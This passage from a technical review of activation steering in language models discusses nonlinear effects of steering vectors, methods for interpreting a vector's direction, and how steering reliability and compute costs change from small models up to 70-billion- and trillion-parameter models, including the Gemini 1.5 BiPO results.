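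L₁(α₁v) + L₂(α₂v) + L₃(α₃v) + L₄(α₄v)

where each L is a loss for one task, combining the likelihood of the desired answers with a KL penalty. If length stood for intensity, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, a longer vector would produce more of the same behaviour.

In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that each steered the model towards a different task. Their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. If concepts combined by addition, the sum would have produced both original behaviours.

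Very simple networks can behave in this way. Let x be the component of an activation along v, and consider three neurons whose combined output is

max(0, x − 5) − 2 max(0, x − 10) + max(0, x − 15)

This is zero up to x = 5, rises to 5 at x = 10, and is zero again from x = 15. Other groups of neurons could respond to other ranges, so that each strength triggers a different behaviour. For the second experiment, let x₁ and x₂ be the components along two perpendicular unit vectors:

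| Vector added | Task 1: max(0, x₁ − x₂) | Task 2: max(0, x₂ − x₁) | Task 3: max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A real model has many thousands of neurons with thresholds like these, and gradient descent can search for a vector that exploits them.

Hewitt's results show that such vectors exist in common language models, but he looked for them deliberately, so the results don't show how often an ordinary steering vector behaves this way. He accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but objects to treating linearity as a fact that interpretability and safety work can rely on. His first experiment at least means that a success at one strength can't be used to predict what the same direction does at another, so a sweep should record which behaviour appears at each strength, as well as how much of the target behaviour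 appears.

The 2024 forum post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors that each made the same model write code.

This result could arise even if the later layers were linear. Suppose the tendency to write code depends only on an activation's component along a unit vector w. In four dimensions, with w = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), each coordinate axis has a component of 0.5 along w. The axes are perpendicular, but a push of length 2 along any of them has the same effect on code-writing as a push of length 1 along w. With 800 perpendicular directions that share the effect equally, each push would have to be about 28 times as long as one along w, because √800 ≈ 28. So if two vectors have the same effect, the one that needs the shorter push is probably closer to what the later layers respond to.

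### Are trained vectors unnatural?

Someone who accepts the linear representation hypothesis can reply that Hewitt's vectors are artefacts of optimisation, and that an averaged vector would be better evidence of how a model represents a concept. Hewitt answers that averages are odd too, and that anyone making this argument needs a definition of "natural" that excludes his counterexamples. He accepts that such a definition may exist.

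Hewitt describes Africa's *Some Intuitions on Steering Vectors* (2026) as arguing for averaged vectors, partly on the grounds that they are natural in some sense. He sees some merit in this intuition but objects that averaged vectors steer less well than trained ones, and that adding an averaged vector does not necessarily produce a natural activation.

A vector could steer a model well and still be a poor guide to its representations, so how well it steers seems irrelevant here. A better argument for averages is that a researcher can compute a difference in means without looking at what the model writes when the vector is added. If the vector then changes the text as intended, it has passed a test it could easily have failed. Success is less surprising with gradient descent, which adjusts thousands of numbers until the model writes the intended text. The advantage of averages shrinks if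 the researcher searches over many layers and strengths, and averaging does not remove confounds such as the quantity cues in the risk-taking study.

One possible definition of "natural" uses the model's ordinary activations. A researcher could record the component along v in many unsteered texts and call a steering strength natural only if it keeps the component within that range. If the component ranged from 0 to 8 in unsteered texts, and the four strengths in an experiment like Hewitt's gave 5, 20, 40 and 80, only the first would qualify. The definition would have to exclude most such vectors without excluding most useful ones, and nobody has yet shown that it does. It also covers only one direction at a time, so an activation could pass and still be an unusual combination of components.

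### Combining vectors

Users may want several changes at once, such as answers that are both formal and concise. The simplest approach is to add the vectors together, but they interfere if they are not perpendicular. For unit vectors v₁ and v₂ at strengths α₁ and α₂, the component along v₁ rises by

α₁ + α₂(v₁·v₂)

If two unit vectors are each added at strength 5 and their cosine similarity is −0.4, the push along each vector's direction is 5 − 2 = 3, which is 40 percent less than intended. Raising both strengths to 8.3 restores the intended push, but the combined vector then has length 9.1, almost twice that of a single vector at strength 5. Even four perpendicular vectors at strength 5 have a combined length of 10. A combination can therefore push activations far enough to damage the text, although each vector alone was safe.

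These corrections deal only with overlap between the vectors. They can't prevent the kind of interaction in Hewitt's second experiment, where later layers respond to the vectors' sum in a new way. Hewitt also cites van der Weij and colleagues and a 2026 paper by Hong and colleagues as evidence that steering for several concepts at once is hard to make robust, although both offer techniques that improve it.

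*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate vectors with one nonlinear classifier that detects several attributes in an activation. While the model runs, its method, K-Steering, computes the gradient of the classifier's output and moves the activation in the direction that makes the wanted attributes more likely according to the classifier. Because the gradient depends on the current activation, the change made for one attribute can depend on the others. As with linear probes, the drawback is that a direction that changes the classifier's output may not change what the model writes.

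In the risk-taking study, pairs of nearly perpendicular vectors usually had the intended effect when combined. But testing every pair quickly becomes a lot of work, since ten vectors make 45 pairs.

### Turning a direction into text

Researchers can also check a vector without steering, by finding out what it represents. A steered model's own reports about what was added are unreliable. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviews a year of experiments in which researchers added a concept vector and asked the model whether it noticed anything. It calls the results fairly messy and concludes that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection. Two newer methods train a separate copy of the model to identify what a vector represents.

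The first is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns an activation h into a written description z, and a second model turns the description back into an activation, R(z). Training reduces the average of

|h − R(z)|²

so a description scores well if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. The trained NLAs recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in activations.

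Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions reflect something that affects the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme for "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and altering related words, then turned both versions back into activations and steered with the difference between the two. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the results were odd.

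The second test is more convincing. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference between the two versions. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. Since the edit did not mention odd numbers, the vector can't have worked just by making a word from the new description more likely.

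NLA descriptions often contain false details. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Recurrence can't be checked for a steering vector, because it has no neighbouring tokens.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, published in November, avoid descriptions. Their maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM) receives a direction v and writes a text x that activates it. Its score is

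s(v, x) = the highest cosine similarity between v and the activation at any token of x

Anyone can check this by running the original model on the text, whereas a description needs a judge or a second trained model.

They tried the method on 334 averaged vectors for AxBench concepts and 119 vectors trained with BiPO, using Qwen3.6-27B. A judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, saw eight texts for each vector and had to pick the right concept from ten:

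| Texts shown to the judge | Averaged vectors (%) | BiPO vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8 | 83.7 |
| NLA descriptions | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| Summary of Jacobian lens tokens | 85.3 | 71.4 |
| Best matches in a 10-million-token corpus | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| Output of the steered model | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| New labelled examples of the concept | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| MAEM texts for a different vector | 0.0 | 4.0 |

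For the averaged vectors, MAEM texts revealed the concept more often than the steered model's output did. A vector can therefore encode the right concept even when steering with it works poorly, and the problem may be the choice of layer or steering strength.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tested directions whose effects they knew because they had installed them. They trained small adapters that each wrote a single direction into the residual stream and made the model produce a few related words after a trigger. When the trigger was a topic word such as "Norway", 85 percent of MAEM texts for that direction contained one of these related words. When the trigger was a three-digit code, only 21 percent did, so a researcher who reads just a few texts can miss a direction's effect entirely.

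A contaminated vector can also score high in the ten-way test. If a politeness vector also contains length, a judge choosing between politeness and nine unrelated concepts will still pick politeness. Reading the texts for anything else they have in common is a better check, but MAEM texts are not very varied. In tests on SAE features, eight MAEM texts were only as varied as 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for corpus search. MAEM failed to activate 6.5 percent of the features even with 64 attempts, and it failed especially often on features that respond to position in lists and tables. Failure to find a text is therefore weak evidence that a direction is meaningless.

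The text that activates a direction can also differ from the text the direction makes the model write. For example, the SAE feature that fired on "primary" made Gemma write "school", but a MAEM would probably produce texts containing "primary" for it. Finally, both methods discard the length of their input, because NLAs scale every activation to length 1 and the MAEM rescales each direction to a standard size. They would therefore work from the same input at all four strengths of a vector like the one in Hewitt's first experiment, and finding the four behaviours would require running the steered model at each strength.

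## Repeating the fit on large models

Most steering studies use models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which fit on a single graphics processor (GPU). A vector from one of these models generally will not transfer to a 70-billion-parameter model, so the researcher has to fit, sweep and test again, using much more compute. It helps to know beforehand whether steering still works at that size.

### Are larger models harder to steer?

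Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that the effect shrinks as models grow. They fitted averaged vectors in the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, added them at every layer in turn, and measured the change in multiple-choice answers for one behaviour, refusal. For a model with x billion parameters, they described the largest change as

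y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

This gives 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Nearly all of the decline occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters. A curve with three adjustable constants can pass exactly through three points, so the formula can't be relied on to predict the value for a fourth model size.

Ali and colleagues suspect that the vector has less effect in a larger model because the model does more computation after the vector is added. Their scaling could also explain the result. They gave each vector the average length of its pair differences without adjusting for the size of the activations, so the vectors may have been smaller relative to the activations in the larger models.

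The audit by Wu, Zhao and Chen shows how much such choices matter. They built vectors for 24 concepts, such as Paris, and measured how much steering raised the log-probability of words for the target relative to words for a rival, such as Tokyo. With unscaled vectors, a fixed layer and strength, and a simpler score based on the first token, the effect rose with every step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the one with 14 billion parameters. It looked like an ability that emerges with scale. When they set the strength relative to the activation's length and chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, the steady rise disappeared:

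| Family | Up to 14 billion parameters, finer search | 24 to 72 billion parameters, coarser search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 9.4 (0.6B), 17.2 (1.7B), 6.9 (4B), 13.2 (8B), 13.1 (14B) | 4.9 (32B) |
| Qwen2.5 | – | 7.1 (72B) |
| Llama 3 | 11.0 (1B), 13.1 (3B), 11.0 (8B) | 4.5 (70B) |
| Gemma 2 | 21.0 (9B) | 22.9 (27B) |
| Mistral | 7.0 (8B) | 5.5 (24B) |
| Phi | 29.4 (3.8B), 17.8 (14B) | – |

Across the five Qwen3 models in the finer search, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in size, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. There are about 4.5 doublings between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, so the interval for the total change runs from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3, compared with an average effect of 12.

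The interval still allows a moderate rise in steerability with size, and Wu, Zhao and Chen estimate that ruling one out would take three to four times as many concepts or models. They also resampled only the concepts, which leaves out the variation between models. An ordinary regression on the five Qwen3 averages, which includes it, gives an interval of roughly −3.7 to 4.3. Each Qwen3 model is a separate training run, and the effect falls from 17.2 to 6.9 between two neighbouring sizes, so something other than size matters a great deal.

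The audit also does not show that the effect shrinks as models get larger. Adding the 32-billion-parameter model would make the Qwen3 slope negative, at about −0.7 per doubling in size. But Wu, Zhao and Chen tried only two layers and three strengths for the large models, versus three layers and five strengths for the small Qwen3 models, so they could more easily have missed the best setting. In Gemma 2, the larger model had the larger effect despite the coarser search. All five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters had effects clearly above zero, from 4.5 in Llama 3.1 70B (interval 3.0 to 6.1) to 22.9 in Gemma 2 27B (18.5 to 27.1).

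Using the same settings for every model could have wrongly suggested that steering collapses in larger ones. With steering at two-thirds of the depth and an added vector as long as the activation, the share of concepts that passed all the controls was 50, 88, 25, 50 and 25 percent from the smallest of the five Qwen3 models to the largest. With settings chosen on held-out concepts, the shares were 71, 100, 79, 79 and 75 percent. Comparing model sizes therefore requires a separate search for settings on each model, and this is the part of the work that takes the most compute.

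### Differences between model families

The largest survey of model families tested other methods. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, used up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of their three methods is a difference in means:

- DoLa adds no vector. It compares the final layer's token probabilities with those the logit lens reads at an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has grown.
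- A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the separate units within an attention part. The averages come from prompts with ten solved examples of a task, such as finding antonyms, and the researcher adds the sum to a prompt with no examples.
- A task vector is the activation from a prompt with five solved examples. It replaces the activation of a prompt with none.

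For function and task vectors, Da Silva and colleagues compared accuracy with what the same model achieved when it saw five examples in its prompt. The table gives the share of combinations of model and task that recovered a given part of that accuracy:

| Part of the five-example accuracy recovered | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, after a search | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
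| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because they use each combination's best result across all the settings tried. Larger size helped only with task vectors, which worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. DoLa, tested on ten models, clearly helped Llama 1 and mostly helped Pythia, but made little difference elsewhere. With DoLa, Qwen 2 72B picked the one true answer 39 percent of the time, down from 44 percent without it.

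Da Silva and colleagues checked whether the number of layers and heads, the vocabulary size, the type of attention or other design choices explained the results, and found no pattern. Further training on instructions helped function vectors on average but harmed task vectors. In one model, a function vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, although the method assumes that a few heads are enough. The study's failure rates can't be assumed to apply to averaged or trained steering vectors, but success in one model family was weak evidence of success in another.

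Steering seems to require a minimum model size for some tasks. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) used vectors to change which of 15 tools a model chose. Steering reached 81 to 100 percent accuracy in instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters and 27 to 92 percent in four smaller ones, though the largest models were not always the best. Gemma 3 270M picked tools no better than chance before steering, so there was no working behaviour to redirect. The logit lens could likewise read more concepts in the larger Pythia models.

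A large model may also correct itself while it is being steered. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* describes answers in which Llama 3.3 70B, pushed towards an irrelevant topic, stopped partway, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question while the vector was still active. Smaller Llama and Gemma models rarely did this. A score based on the first token would miss such a recovery, so tests on large models need long answers.

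*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, predicts that single-vector methods will fail in stronger models. It compares weak steering to an intrusive thought, which people usually notice and don't act on, and strong steering to a delusion. The recoveries in Llama 3.3 70B fit the comparison with intrusive thoughts. But the analogy doesn't predict the model size at which steering should fail, and steering still had positive effects in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

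### Storing activations

Take a model with 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers, the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B. Each number takes two bytes in a 16-bit format, so one token produces

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1.3 megabytes

of activations, and a million tokens produce 1.3 terabytes. A contrast set of 500 multiple-choice examples is no trouble, because the researcher needs only the last token of each, or 0.66 gigabytes in all. Long generated texts are the problem, since every token counts.

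A difference in means doesn't require storing any of this. The researcher can keep a running total for each layer and each side of the contrast set, add each new activation to it, and discard the activation. At four bytes per number, the totals for all 80 layers take about 5 megabytes, however many tokens the model reads. The totals need more precision than 16 bits because a small number added to a very large one can vanish in rounding. The signal-to-noise ratio needs only one further running total per layer and side, for the squared length of the activations, because

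Tr Σ = average of |h|² − |average of h|²

Other methods save less. Linear discriminant analysis needs the covariance between every pair of dimensions, a table of 67 million numbers per layer, or about 21 gigabytes for all 80 layers. Training probes and sparse autoencoders takes many passes over the same activations, so the researcher must either store them or run the model again. Storing activations from only a few layers reduces the space needed.

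### The cost of a full sweep

Choosing a layer and strength costs far more than fitting an average. A sweep of 80 layers and 10 strengths, with 100 prompts and answers of 200 tokens, generates

80 × 10 × 100 × 200 = 16 million tokens

for a single concept. At 1,000 tokens per second, this takes 4.4 hours. For 500 concepts, the number in AxBench, it takes 93 days, before any judge has graded the answers.

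The simplest way to reduce the computation is to test only some of the layers at first. A researcher could try every eighth layer with four strengths and 30 prompts, then test the best layer and the two layers on each side of it with all 10 strengths and 100 prompts. The first pass generates 240,000 tokens and the second a million, together about a thirteenth of the full sweep. A coarse search can miss a narrow peak between the sampled layers, so a low score from one is weak evidence that a concept cannot be steered.

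Using one steering strength for all concepts saves more compute. Yang and colleagues chose a single strength per method when they tested how much data the methods need and how they perform in other languages. A shared strength will be wrong for some concepts, so it suits comparing methods better than choosing the final strength for one vector. Yang and colleagues also saved compute by running the compute-heavy benchmarks on a fixed sample of 50 concepts and the lighter ones on all 500.

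For a first filter, a logit difference replaces the 200 generated tokens with one pass over the prompt.

### What gradients need

Trained vectors also add a memory problem, because computing the gradient requires the intermediate results of every layer after the vector. The vectors themselves are tiny. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained one at each of 16 layers in Qwen3-4B, for a total of 40,960 numbers, or about 0.001 percent of the model.

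A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes of memory in a 16-bit format. If the software also computes a gradient for every weight, as it does by default in ordinary training, it needs another 140 gigabytes for unused gradients. Wu, Zhao and Chen had this problem when they measured how much each neuron affected the loss in models with 14 billion parameters or more. They froze all the weights and computed gradients only at the recorded activations. This gave numerically identical results and let the calculation fit in memory.

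Training a vector requires storing the model's intermediate results even when its weights are frozen. For 1,000 tokens, the layer outputs alone take 1.3 gigabytes, and the calculations within the layers can take more than ten times as much. A vector at layer 60 of 80 needs these results only for the last quarter of the network, so training at later layers takes less memory as well as less time.

Activation checkpointing reduces the memory further. The software keeps only some of the results, such as each layer's input, and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which adds roughly one more forward pass of computation. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) used it to train models with 100 and 220 billion parameters. These measures make a single training run on a large model feasible. But tuning on smaller models took 72 runs for each combination of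 loss (RePS or likelihood) and type of edit, and repeating that on a large model would still require a lot of computation.

### Quantised and divided models

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a limited set of values. At 8 bits, a model with 70 billion parameters takes 70 gigabytes instead of 140, and at 4 bits it takes 35. The activations and the steering vector can stay in a 16-bit format.

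Rounding a model's weights changes its activations. More examples will not average the change away, because the same rounded weights process every example. A vector fitted on the full-precision model may therefore be slightly wrong for the quantised one, so fitting and testing on the version that will be used is safer.

Wu, Zhao and Chen ran their large models in 4 or 8 bits and checked the effect of this in one of them, Qwen3 32B. Steering had an effect of 4.9 in the 8-bit version and 4.3 in the 16-bit version, with overlapping intervals. This suggests that 8-bit rounding does little harm to averaged vectors for concrete concepts. They did not test 4 bits, which allow only 16 possible values before scaling, or vectors that gradient descent has fitted closely to the later layers.

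Models that are still too large have to be divided between GPUs. One way is to give each machine a block of consecutive layers. Another is to split the matrices within a layer, so that each GPU computes part of the result. The 220-billion-parameter model just mentioned was divided into eight blocks of layers, each on its own machine, with parts of each layer split among that machine's 12 processors.

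When each machine holds whole layers, only the machine with the chosen layer needs to add the steering vector. If the layer's matrices are instead split across eight GPUs, each GPU may hold a partial sum of the layer's output, and software that adds αv on all of them before combining the sums moves the activation by 8αv. This mistake is easy to miss because a sweep over α would still find a good strength, but that strength would be wrong on any other set-up. To catch the error, the researcher can record the complete activation with and without steering and check that the difference is αv.

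### Screening concepts and moving vectors

Tan and colleagues found that similar datasets were steerable in both of their models, which suggests that a dataset that fails in one model is likely to fail in another. Researchers can therefore use a small model to rank a long list of concepts by how likely they are to be steerable in a large one. The final choice shouldn't depend on the small model alone, since it may lack a concept or ability that the large model has, as the smallest Gemma did with tools.

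As a second screen, the researcher can compute the signal-to-noise ratio at all 80 layers of the large model while fitting the difference in means, then limit the sweep to the concepts and layers where the two sets of examples separate best. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the ratio only on smaller models, so the researcher would need to check any cut-off at 70 billion parameters.

A fitted vector is easiest to reuse between closely related models. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted vectors in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and applied them without refitting to two other models with 1.5 billion parameters and the same architecture. Both were made by training the first model further, so they were likely to share its coordinates. Even between such models, the best steering strength may change, so it is worth searching for again.

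Two models with different widths need a map between their activations. The researcher runs the same texts through both and fits

h_large ≈ W h_small + b

by least squares. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so b cancels and the transferred vector is

v_large = W v_small

If the small model has width 2,560 and the large model has width 8,192, the map W contains 21 million numbers, and fitting it requires activations from well over 2,560 tokens. This is practical, but it saves little computation for a difference in means, which can be computed directly with only a few hundred passes through the large model. Transfer would save more for trained vectors, but they are the most likely to depend on exactly how the small model's later layers respond, which W does not capture. A transferred vector is probably most useful as a starting point for further training.

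### Vectors generated from descriptions

If the number of concepts accounts for most of the compute, a network can learn to produce the vectors. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs part of another network's settings. It reads a description such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" and returns a steering vector. During training, they added this vector to the frozen model and updated the hypernetwork to make answers that show the concept more likely, passing the gradient back through the frozen model.

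They used about 16,000 AxBench concepts with 72 instructions each. The best version also reads the activations that the steered model produces for the user's prompt, so the vector depends on both the concept and the prompt. Scores are out of 2 on AxBench's scale:

| Input to the hypernetwork | Gemma 2 2B, new concepts | Gemma 2 2B, trained concepts | Gemma 2 9B, new concepts | Gemma 2 9B, trained concepts |
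|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Description and text of the prompt | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Description and activations | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Prompting, for comparison | 0.76 | 0.73 | 1.09 | 1.08 |

On new concepts, the best version scored higher than ReFT-r1, which had trained a separate vector for each concept and scored 0.51 and 0.63, but lower than prompting. The score on new concepts rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training concepts was multiplied by a fixed factor, so each further gain of the same size requires adding more concepts than the last.

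Yang and colleagues retested HyperSteer on 50 concepts in Gemma 2 2B with a wider set of measures:

| Change from the unsteered model (grades out of 2) | HyperSteer | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Concept, English prompts | +0.79 | +0.96 |
| Relevance to the instruction, English prompts | −0.34 | −0.11 |
| Concept, prompts in four other languages | +0.80 | +1.03 |
| Relevance to the instruction, prompts in four other languages | −0.72 | −0.20 |

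Answers steered with the generated vectors expressed the concept as well in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English, but they strayed much further from the question. A hypernetwork trained on English instructions therefore needs testing in the languages its users write in.

How much work the hypernetwork would save on a large model is uncertain. Sun and colleagues built it from a copy of the steered model with the later layers removed, and starting from trained weights instead of random ones helped considerably. A similar copy of a 70-billion-parameter model would also be very large, and training it would require gradients for all its weights. A copy with far fewer layers might be enough. In a test on ten concepts, cutting the hypernetwork from 20 layers to 2 lowered the score on new concepts only from 0.62 to 0.55. Sun and colleagues list model scale as a limitation of their work,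 since both models they steered were small.

### Why curved fits scale worse

The contrast set for a straight direction needs two groups of examples, whatever the size of the model. A curve needs a labelled group for each value, and a surface needs one for each combination of values. With 50 examples per group, ten levels of politeness require 500 examples. Combining them with ten levels of formality requires 5,000, and adding a third trait with ten levels requires 50,000.

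The number of test runs also grows with the number of values. The weekday experiment uses 50 steps and 16 prompts, so covering every ordered pair of days takes 42 × 50 × 16 = 33,600 runs at one layer. With the same settings, 100 ages would take almost 8 million runs.

The labels are useful only if the researcher knows how to arrange them, and for traits such as sycophancy the researcher doesn't. A wrong guess can also appear to succeed, because the shape found depends on which shapes the researcher tests for. Wu, Zhao and Chen had this problem when they searched for neurons that respond to numbers. Ranking neurons by linear correlation with the number found only those whose activity rose or fell steadily. When they used a ranking that also allowed curves, they found neurons in every model whose activity peaked at particular numbers.

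When the layout is known, it can be read from models of any size. Linear probes recovered latitude and longitude from the activations for 45 city names in all 17 models, with no sign of failure at 70 or 72 billion parameters. They explained roughly 43 to 68 percent of the variation in most of the models. Steering along a layout is much harder than reading it. The spline experiments on days and ages used a model with only 8 billion parameters, and the strongest free-text result from a flow method came from one with 9 billion.

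### Mixture-of-experts models and models above 100 billion parameters

Many of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, which split each feed-forward layer into several networks, called experts, and use a router to send each token to a few of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which needs memory for 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for each token. A sweep therefore takes less computation than the model's total size suggests, though the whole model must still fit in memory.

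In a mixture-of-experts model, the researcher can still add a vector to the residual stream in the usual way, but the router takes the steered activation as input and may select different experts. Suppose the router scores two experts at 2.0 and 1.9 and uses only the higher one. If steering raises only the second score, by 0.05 per unit of strength, the router keeps using the first expert until the strength passes 2, then switches to the second. The effect of steering could therefore jump at certain strengths, so researchers have reason to test more strengths than in an ordinary model and to record which experts the router selects. *MASCing* (2026) makes use of the expert structure, proposing masks instead of added vectors to configure the model's behavior.

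The clearest public example above 100 billion parameters is *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. Its engineers modified an inference server, the software that runs a model efficiently for many requests, to record activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. They collected 3 billion activations overnight and could steer the model in the middle of its reasoning. Each activation contains 7,168 numbers, so at 16 bits per number the collection would fill about 43 terabytes.

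This shows that fitting and steering are technically possible at a trillion parameters, but showing how reliably vectors work at that scale would take held-out scores and controls over many concepts. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gghfez has published steering vectors for a newer Kimi model as *Kimi K2.6 control vectors*, using another common name for steering vectors. Their publication doesn't show how well they work either.

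### The Gemini 1.5 result

Google DeepMind has reported one of the few tests of trained vectors in a lab's own models, with largely negative results. Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout) and Mark Kurzeja used BiPO, which they call BiDPO, to try to make Gemini 1.5 more truthful. They tried trained vectors because averaged ones had worked well in Gemini 1.0 but, on early evidence, did not in Gemini 1.5.

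They trained each vector on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and compared it with putting all 256 questions and their answers in the prompt, and with training a LoRA on the same questions. In the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, LoRA raised it by 17.8, and the long prompt raised it by only 4.2, from 74.6 to 78.8 percent. Training a vector for one step on a single question raised accuracy by more than 10 points. An internal team that tried steering for its own purpose strongly preferred it to a system prompt.

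Google then updated the models. In the second version, the vector still raised accuracy from 75 to 92.6 percent, but the long prompt reached 95 percent and LoRA reached at least that. Training on a single question no longer helped significantly. The vector also made free-text answers slightly worse, which the researchers confirmed by rating pairs of answers without knowing which came from the steered model. The internal team now strongly preferred the system prompt, and the project ended.

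The vector's gain on the multiple-choice test was slightly larger than before, but the model had become much better at learning from examples in its prompt. TurnTrout and Kurzeja conclude that the first version of the model had been unusually poor at this, which had made steering look good by comparison. Steering can therefore lose its advantage over prompting with examples when the model improves, even if the vector works as well as before.

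The vector ends up only 2.4 percentage points behind the long prompt, or about six answers on a validation set of 256 questions. The evidence that the vector is no better than prompting is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is worse.

The data was also poor. One apparent success, a rise from 25 to 56 percent on a separate test of made-up answers, came from a labelling error that had swapped the right and wrong answers. TurnTrout and Kurzeja came to doubt the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, because a vector could score well by picking up simple patterns in its answers. Comparing the methods is still informative because they all used the same questions, but the gains may have little to do with truthfulness.

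### Models that only their developers can steer

Outside researchers can't repeat such tests on closed models, because an ordinary interface returns text and not activations. *From Behavior to Mechanism* compared the responses of six leading models, but it had no access to the activations of four of them, and it fitted a direction in only one, Llama 3.3 70B. Steering with that direction raised the rate of one kind of response from 0 to 86 percent, while a random vector of equal length had no effect. This is a strong effect at 70 billion parameters, but it was shown for only one behaviour in one model. Goedecke points out that only OpenAI could find or offer steering vectors for GPT-5.5, and adds that a laboratory that wants a model to behave differently will usually just train it.

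Laboratories use steering in research on their own models. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along SAE features as part of its safety assessment before release. Anthropic also used internal methods of this kind to study a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of its *System Card* (2026). These assessments cover particular models and don't compare steerability across model sizes or vectors with a tuned prompt, as the Gemini project did.

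Controlled public comparisons of steering vectors by model size therefore stop at 72 billion parameters, and the evidence above 14 billion comes from coarse searches over a few models. No published results establish whether steering is as reliable in a trillion-parameter model as in a small one.
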